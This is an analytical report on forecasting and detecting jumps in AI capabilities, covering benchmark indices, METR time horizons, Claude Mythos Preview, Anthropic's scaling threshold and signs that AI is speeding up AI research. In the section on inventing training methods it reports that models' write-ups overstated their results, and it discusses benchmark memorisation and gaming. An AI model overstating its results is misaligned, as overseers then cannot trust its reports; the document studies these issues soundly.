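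### A wrong trend or a missed break?

A forecast can fail because the forecaster misjudged the existing trend or because the trend changed, so a large surprise does not necessarily mean the trend changed.

The formula behind the capability index treats a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of a model's ability. If ability rises by a steady 0.35 a year, about the pace before April 2024, the best score on a test with a steep slope of 6 could go from 1% to 8%, then 43%, then 86% in successive years. Someone who saw the rise from 1% to 8% and added another seven points would forecast 15%, which is 28 points too low, even though ability kept growing at the same rate. The MATH forecast may have failed partly for this reason. Open mathematical problems can mislead forecasters in the same way, because a model gets no public credit for almost solving one. Steadily improving models may solve none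 for years and then several in a few months.

A forecaster who had fitted the index correctly in April 2024 would have made a different mistake. By extending the old trend line, they would have missed a change in the trend and predicted only about half the growth that followed.

Forecasts can also imply a sudden change in trend that nobody mentions. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their April and May 2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would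 pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected that only in 2030. Together, the two answers imply that growth would slow after 2026 to one doubling every two and a half years or more. The medians need not come from the same people, so perhaps no single expert believed this, but a planner who used both numbers would be assuming a sharp slowdown without knowing it.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The horizon had already reached the range that experts and superforecasters expected for December. This does not show whether growth had sped up or one unusually strong model had appeared early, and time horizon estimates are imprecise. The superforecasters' December forecast of 3.5 hours was similar to the experts', but they expected eight hours by 2028, so they were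 assuming a much milder slowdown than the experts were.

Long-range forecasts are harder still to check. Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Revisions this large suggest that the earlier dates were poorly supported, but they are not evidence that the new ones are right. Sarma and colleagues also note that changing the wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, and that too few AI forecasts have come due to check how well calibrated the forecasters are (whether, for example, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance happen).

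Forecasts can also be misread when the wording of the question is overlooked. In the 2026 survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, but the question asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming they did so before 2100. Experts might disagree for years about a system that already met the definition. The panel's first report presented the answers to another question as the probabilities of three scenarios for AI progress. That question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description, so someone who was 90% sure that a narrow majority would choose slow progress might have answered 55%. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

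Nearly all the AI forecasts that could be checked so far are about trends in capability, so they are poor evidence of whether people can foresee a change of rules in a company or a government. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later panel survey also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. To test whether the answers show any skill, the institute could borrow the no-change rule from the conflict contests and compare the answers with a forecast that current policy will continue.

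## How soon can a jump in AI capabilities be seen in test results?

The growth rate of AI capabilities nearly doubled in April 2024, according to an index built by Ho and colleagues, but they published this finding only in December 2025, twenty months later. METR's researchers had pointed to a possible speed-up in time horizons in March 2025, eleven months after the change. More frequent testing could have shortened these delays but not eliminated them, because models take months to rise clearly above the old trend after growth speeds up. Anyone who reports a speed-up before then will often be wrong.

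### From test scores to one scale

Nobody can tell from one benchmark how much a model has improved. The index's formula shows why. Turned round, it gives a model's capability *C* from its score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

*C* = *D* + (1/*α*) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73%. The log-odds of the score go from 0 to about 1, so *C* has risen by 1/*α*. Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the rise represents nearly two years of progress if the slope *α* is 1, but less than four months if it is 6. The slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, and you can't calculate it from the two scores alone.

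The index solves this problem by using models that have been tested on several benchmarks. If a model scores 73% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, its capability is 1. If it also scores 50% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must be 1 too. Researchers can then use the harder benchmark to measure the capability of a later model that gets nearly everything right on the easy one. With enough overlapping results, the fitting program can estimate the slopes as well. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to keep the overlap strong.

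The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues had to fix one benchmark in place. The arbitrary zero and unit do not affect the detection of a break, because they do not change the ratio between two growth rates. The choice of benchmarks matters more. When they refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, the growth rate ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year.

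### How long a doubled rate takes to show

In a hypothetical example, an index rises by 10 points a year. One leading model appears each quarter, and models' scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then the rate doubles to 20 points a year. The next model should score 2.5 points above the old trend, the one after that 5 points, and so on. If an observer averages these gaps to reduce the scatter, the standard error of that average after *n* models is 3/√*n*.

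| Months after the break | New models | Expected average gap (points) | Standard error (points) | Gap in standard errors | Chance that the measured gap exceeds two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 12% |
| 6 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 41% |
| 9 | 3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 12 | 4 | 6.25 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 98% |

An observer who waits for a gap of two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, will usually need about nine months if they know the old trend exactly. If they have to estimate the trend from the eight models of the previous two years, they will need about fifteen months, because any error in the slope grows as they extend the line.

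They could lower the standard, but that would cause more false alarms. Even two standard errors is not very strict when the check is repeated. If growth never changes, the newest model will still land that far above the trend about 2% of the time. Over four years of quarterly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31%.

A jump in level is easier to spot than a doubled growth rate. If a single advance lifts every later model by 5 points, or half a year's progress, the average gap above the old trend is 1.7 standard errors after one model and 2.4 after two. But the two are hard to tell apart at first. The expected gaps for the first two models are 5 and 5 points after a jump, and 2.5 and 5 points after the growth rate doubles. A scatter of 3 points easily hides that difference.

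### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data covering ten years, 600 models and 30 benchmarks. In the simulation, the rate of capability growth doubled at the start of 2027, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. From the remaining scores, the fitting program estimated the models' capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the leading models and estimated the break point between them. They counted a detection if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by more than a set factor.

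With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. This is much quicker than nine months, mainly because the simulation has more models and less scatter. It includes 60 models a year, although only the leading ones count towards the trend. In the paper's example settings, the models scatter by about 0.05 units, or roughly one month of progress, while the 3-point scatter in the invented case equals more than three and a half months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method detected the change 27% sooner when all the models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Growth that quadrupled was only slightly quicker to detect than growth that doubled.

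The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely when there was an acceleration as when there wasn't. For someone who thought an acceleration had a 10% chance beforehand, an alarm would justify raising that to about 23% at most. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to flag periods that deserve a closer look.

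The real break of 2024 is also hard to date. The researchers think the likely cause was the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first such model, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024, about five months after the fitted break point. Either something else had already sped up progress, or the fitted date is a few months too early.

### Saturated tests, tuned models and uneven units

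A saturated test, on which the best models already score close to the maximum, can hide a large improvement. On a test of 100 questions with a slope of 6, luck alone typically shifts a model's estimated capability by less than one month of progress if it scores 50%. At 99%, the shift is nearly four months, because one more wrong answer changes the estimate a lot. Errors in the answer key make this worse. METR's tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026, and Cotra, who now works there, attributed the very wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to this. METR also had few very long tasks, and had often guessed how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

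New benchmarks have the opposite fault. Most models score near zero on them, so the fitting program has little information to work with, and Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty.

Companies can also train models for the kinds of task that appear in tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. Most of the 14 were about cybersecurity or machine learning, and OpenAI had openly aimed to make its coding models better at such work. A company could therefore raise its score substantially without intending to influence METR's chart.

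Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such tuning by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which a leading company had published results with ten on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to about two months of progress at the recent rate, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, tuning would look like an acceleration only if it increased over time.

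Time horizons can also mislead because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range would show a sudden surge in time horizon even if they were improving no faster than before.

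Other errors affect the level of the time horizons more than their trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis did not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

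### Abilities that appear suddenly

Overall scores can rise smoothly while a particular ability seems to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of tasks that small language models failed almost completely and larger ones could do, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps were caused by the way the tests were scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show a sudden rise even if the model has been making steadily fewer mistakes.

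A hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how a model's results can look like a new ability by one measure and close to the trend by another. In the test, called "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. According to *How good is Mythos?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three attempts out of ten. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was only slightly above the trend.

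A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of finishing is

*p*³².

When *p*, the model's chance of success on each step, is 90%, it finishes the whole task 3% of the time, and ten attempts will probably include no success. Raising *p* by six percentage points, to about 96%, raises the completion rate to 30%.

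Schaeffer's group has the stronger argument if the aim is to study growth rates, because a count of completed attacks would suggest a break even where success rates on the individual steps show little change. The jump is still real for a network's owner, since an attacker who fails at step 28 may do far less damage than one who finishes. The scoring explanation also does not rule out true jumps. A new training method could abruptly raise the success rate on each step, and a finer score would then show a jump too.

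Partial scores can therefore give some warning that an ability is about to appear. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's 28 steps were a sign that a complete attack was close. But such scores are not always public. The institute reported that the released version of Mythos Preview completed a harder network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. It did not give Mythos Preview's average number of steps, so outsiders could not tell how sudden the change was.

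### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, the model was five to seven months ahead of the trend of earlier Claude models. The result appears in the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks.

The company also compared growth before and after a break point, and found that it sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the break was placed. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. But Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, and over two months a 3-point error in one model's score changes the estimated growth rate by about 18 points a year, which is more than the whole earlier rate. Errors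 of that size are quite possible. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of this part of the card, notes that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Anthropic warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

Critics doubted that the jump was good evidence about AI progress in general. Anthropic's chart included only its own models, and a company catching up with a rival will see a jump in its own trend even if the industry's best models are improving no faster than before. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Ramez Naam argued that Claude had caught up in this way, going from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

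*How good is Mythos?* reached a similar view to Naam's with a different calculation. It estimated Mythos Preview's place on the public version of the index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains for all companies' models. The model came out one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to almost four months ahead. With benchmarks the post considers better, the estimate was two months ahead, with a range from about a week to four and a half months.

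Individual benchmarks gave very different estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, it scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead. But OpenAI had found serious faults, such as rejecting correct solutions, in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. Without luck or prior knowledge of the answers, a model should therefore score no more than about 84%, so *How good is Mythos?* suggests that Mythos Preview had memorised some of them. Anthropic maintains that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. On SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of problems designed to avoid memorisation, the model was about three months ahead.

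How far a model appears ahead of the trend also depends on the date assigned to it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the same online summary, Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A model with that score in February would have been about six weeks further ahead of the trend. If Anthropic had waited until June to announce the same model, its lead would have looked two months shorter. *How good is Mythos?* argues that the comparison may overstate Mythos Preview's lead, because the public chart dates other models by their general release.

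Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards. It attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot check this. If a single advance was responsible, capabilities should jump once and then grow at the old rate. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. That is weak evidence for a one-off jump, because Opus 4.7 was a less capable model and did not extend the frontier. In June Anthropic said the AI research abilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, were on the expected trend line. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits a lasting change in growth better, but it came seven months after Mythos Preview.

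### Two answers about hacking

Anthropic had claimed a leap in hacking ability in particular, and outside analysts disagreed about it for two months. In May 2026, *How good is Mythos?* combined the available hacking tests and put Mythos less than one month ahead of the trend, or at most 2.6 months ahead on optimistic assumptions. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put it seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The June analysis put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had looked equally good in May, about three months ahead.

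Part of the difference arose because some of the early results were for an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The rest came largely from saturated tests. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this near-tie as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that the test is essentially saturated. CyberGym's instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the flaw described, and leading models cause a crash at least 95% of the time when any flaw counts. Two newer and harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the models.

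Epoch AI's answer is more convincing because it is based on the finished model and on tests that could still tell the two apart. It applies mainly to exploiting known flaws. There were also signs of a jump in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked.

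A real jump in one ability therefore took about two months to show clearly in public results, even though Anthropic announced it on the first day. Without the announcement, fewer people would have been looking for it.

### Why measurement is getting harder

By November 2026 METR had added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. One reason is cost. An evaluator who times two skilled people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours has to pay for 3,200 hours of work, and the tasks may be too easy for the best models within months.

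Another reason is that the easiest abilities to test are also the easiest to train. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Benchmark designers favour the same subjects because automatic checking takes little work. An index made from such tests will tend to reflect the areas where models improve fastest.

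METR tried to correct for this with tasks that need judgement. Models failed to design a useful evaluation and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results are useful evidence that progress is uneven, but the tasks are not yet much use for spotting a sudden jump. A test on which every model gets zero is as uninformative as one on which every model gets full marks, because models could improve a good deal before any of them produced a useful evaluation. METR's staff also have to judge the designs themselves, which limits how many they can score and how quickly.

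If judgement began to improve abruptly, the existing indices might not show it for some time. They could also make it look as if AI in general had sped up when only coding and mathematics had. Naam's comparison with companies' internal data points to this second problem, since horizons in real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from benchmarks.

### Can training compute give earlier notice?

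Some observers watch training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, hoping to predict a jump before anyone tests the model. A company has to arrange the chips, buildings and electricity for a very large training run well in advance, and outsiders can see some of these preparations. If bigger runs reliably produced better models, observers could use compute to predict a jump many months ahead.

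In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for large models in Biden's 2023 executive order. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent progress.

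Ho and colleagues had found something similar from public data. They modelled capability as

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is the training compute and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. On this estimate, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress. Better algorithms add about 0.30 units a year with no extra compute at all, which is more than half of the total growth. Put another way, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next and 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. The sixfold figure is very uncertain, and the paper's range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

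A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss more and more capable models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need less compute than anyone monitors. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had written only about "most" of the models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, an unusually large training run could still signal an unusually large jump in capabilities, and Mythos Preview might be an example. Anthropic has not published the compute figure that would settle this.

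Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. A company's total computing capacity may therefore indicate how fast its algorithms will improve, even if the size of its final training runs does not. This would provide strategic warning at most, because nobody can tell from a new data centre which experiment will succeed or when.

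Pretraining loss is another possible early indicator. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's figures in November 2026 and proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Loss helps a company forecast how strong a model will be before the company can run most benchmarks, but outsiders get no advance notice unless the company publishes the number promptly. Loss also leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Companies make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning, so someone who watched only loss could have missed much of the speed-up that Ho and colleagues attribute to those models.

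## What signs show that AI is speeding up AI research?

Test scores show faster growth only once it is under way, so earlier warning requires looking at its causes. Sarma and colleagues put AI's help with AI research first among these causes. If a model helps researchers build a better model, the better one can help them more, and each round of research may go faster than the last. AI research acceleration is the factor by which this help speeds up progress toward better AI.

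AI's effect on the speed of AI research can keep growing or level off. Suppose a company needs eight months to build each generation of models without AI's help. If each new generation speeds up the work by another 25%, the next three take 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 months, and the times keep shrinking. If the first speedup is 25% but each later one is half the size of the one before, they take 6.4, 5.7 and 5.4 months, and the time settles at about five. The two cases don't differ in the first generation, and they differ by two and a half weeks in the second.

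Signs that AI is speeding up AI research should appear inside companies first. Researchers notice that experiments take less time to set up before those experiments produce a better model. Employees then usually use the better model before customers can, and outside evaluators publish their results even later.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the most detailed review inside a company so far at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

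Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
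| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got a wider range when it changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. It is therefore hard to tell a slight speed-up from a near tripling using the benchmark scores alone. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, making its later growth look more impressive than it was. However, the newest unreleased models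 made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI research acceleration is about 1.8. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

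Anthropic could redact anything not already public. It removed evidence including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

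METR has some reasons to be lenient. It takes no payment from AI companies and is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), but it needs the companies' permission for inside access. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. But METR also published a review that criticised Anthropic's own account of the acceleration, so it seems unlikely that METR was simply repeating the company's view.

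### A threshold set at two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for deciding when models need stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

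In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

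In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

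METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An error of 2% would be enough to push a measurement of 1.97 over the threshold, and nobody can measure the acceleration of AI research nearly that precisely. A company this close to its threshold can defend saying either that it has crossed it or that it hasn't, so readers need to see the estimate and its range as well as the company's conclusion.

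In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Expected progress counts under the policy, so Anthropic could announce this without conceding that METR was right about July. If METR was right, the public learned nearly four months late that Anthropic had met the threshold.

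A threshold based on forecasts can give earlier warning than one based on results. However, outsiders can't check forecasts they can't see, and METR could not describe the forecasts.

### How much faster do researchers feel?

Staff surveys are easy to run, and the answers could change months before any test score does. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, employees who voted said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because in its own experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them about 20% of their time.

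A controlled experiment is the best check on people's impressions, but METR found its experiment harder to repeat as AI tools became more useful. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the ones who refused, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

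Even if staff really are 12 times faster, progress is not. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from better algorithms and half from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives the two inputs equal importance,

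algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute),

so tripling progress with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range for this step is roughly four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after allowing for this Cotra suggests a figure of about ten, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on using a square root, which means an exponent of 0.5 on labour. If the exponent were 0.3, making staff 12 times faster would raise algorithmic progress only 2.1 times, and if it were 0.7, 5.7 times. A survey can show that AI is helping more, but working out how fast the models are improving also requires knowing how much a shortage of compute holds the research back.

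Outside estimates were much lower earlier in the year. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 in January. That estimate covers only engineering and describes weaker models, so it does not contradict the later polls, but the large gap shows that there is little agreement on what to ask.

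### How much of the code does AI write?

Companies publish figures on code more readily than most internal data. In August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Webull. This share is a poor measure of change because it can't exceed 100%, so a large increase in output can look small. If AI's share rises from 80% to 95% while people write as much code as before, the total amount of code quadruples.

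The amount of code researchers produce can also be a misleading sign. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from Anthropic's figures on code output how much more its researchers were getting done, though some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. Part of his argument is that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and always need both in the same proportion, even instant coding can at most double what they produce. If the amount of code more than doubles, either AI is also helping with the other half or people are writing code they would not have bothered with before. The discussion of Kwa's post includes an example of the second case, in which easier coding lets people test more product ideas but they find good ones about as often as before.

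The share of a company's code that AI writes probably rises well before research speeds up much, so it is an early but unreliable sign. A company could automate nearly all of its coding while its researchers still spend most of the week deciding what to try and waiting for results.

### Can models choose the right experiments?

Once coding takes little effort, good judgement about what to test, which researchers call research taste, matters more. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure one part of it, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a model. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI model, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions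 and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

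But the final scores, regardless of the compute used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. One possible reason for the difference is that scores improve slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and takes another 20 to gain the last 5%. A model that is only about 5% better at every stage will reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A small gain in quality can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency. The efficiency may still matter, because researchers who need half as much computing time can fit in twice as many projects.

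When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted TasteVal's trend into a published model of AI progress, the estimated chance of runaway progress from better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend will continue and that TasteVal's tasks represent real research at the leading companies. The tasks are easy to check and give quick feedback, which suits AI models.

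*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found less evidence of good judgement. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Another AI system then attempted them all. AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new, but judged only 73 of those to be non-obvious and to go beyond the original paper as well. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each model had written. In TasteVal a model can learn from each result before it chooses the next experiment, whereas in *rTaste* it had to rank them all beforehand. Models may be good at improving an approach step by step but not at judging which new ideas are worth pursuing.

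### Can models invent a training method?

Inventing a new training method is a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent one to match a recent method that researchers had devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so they had less to invent.

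A model that matched the human method without having seen it would be strong evidence that AI could drive research by itself, because few weaker abilities could produce that result. A failure is much weaker evidence that AI is not speeding up research. Epoch AI published its results while METR was finishing its work at Anthropic, where the pace of research had apparently already doubled. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. An observer who waited for AI to invent methods unaided would therefore have missed the acceleration. Each test is also useful only for a short time, because later models learn about the method from the published research.

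### Models that stay inside the company

Companies sometimes keep a strong model to themselves for months, or never release it. Including such models can change the apparent trend in capabilities. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, data on Anthropic's internal models made it implausible that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grown at the old rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue this. METR dated each internal model from when most employees could use it.

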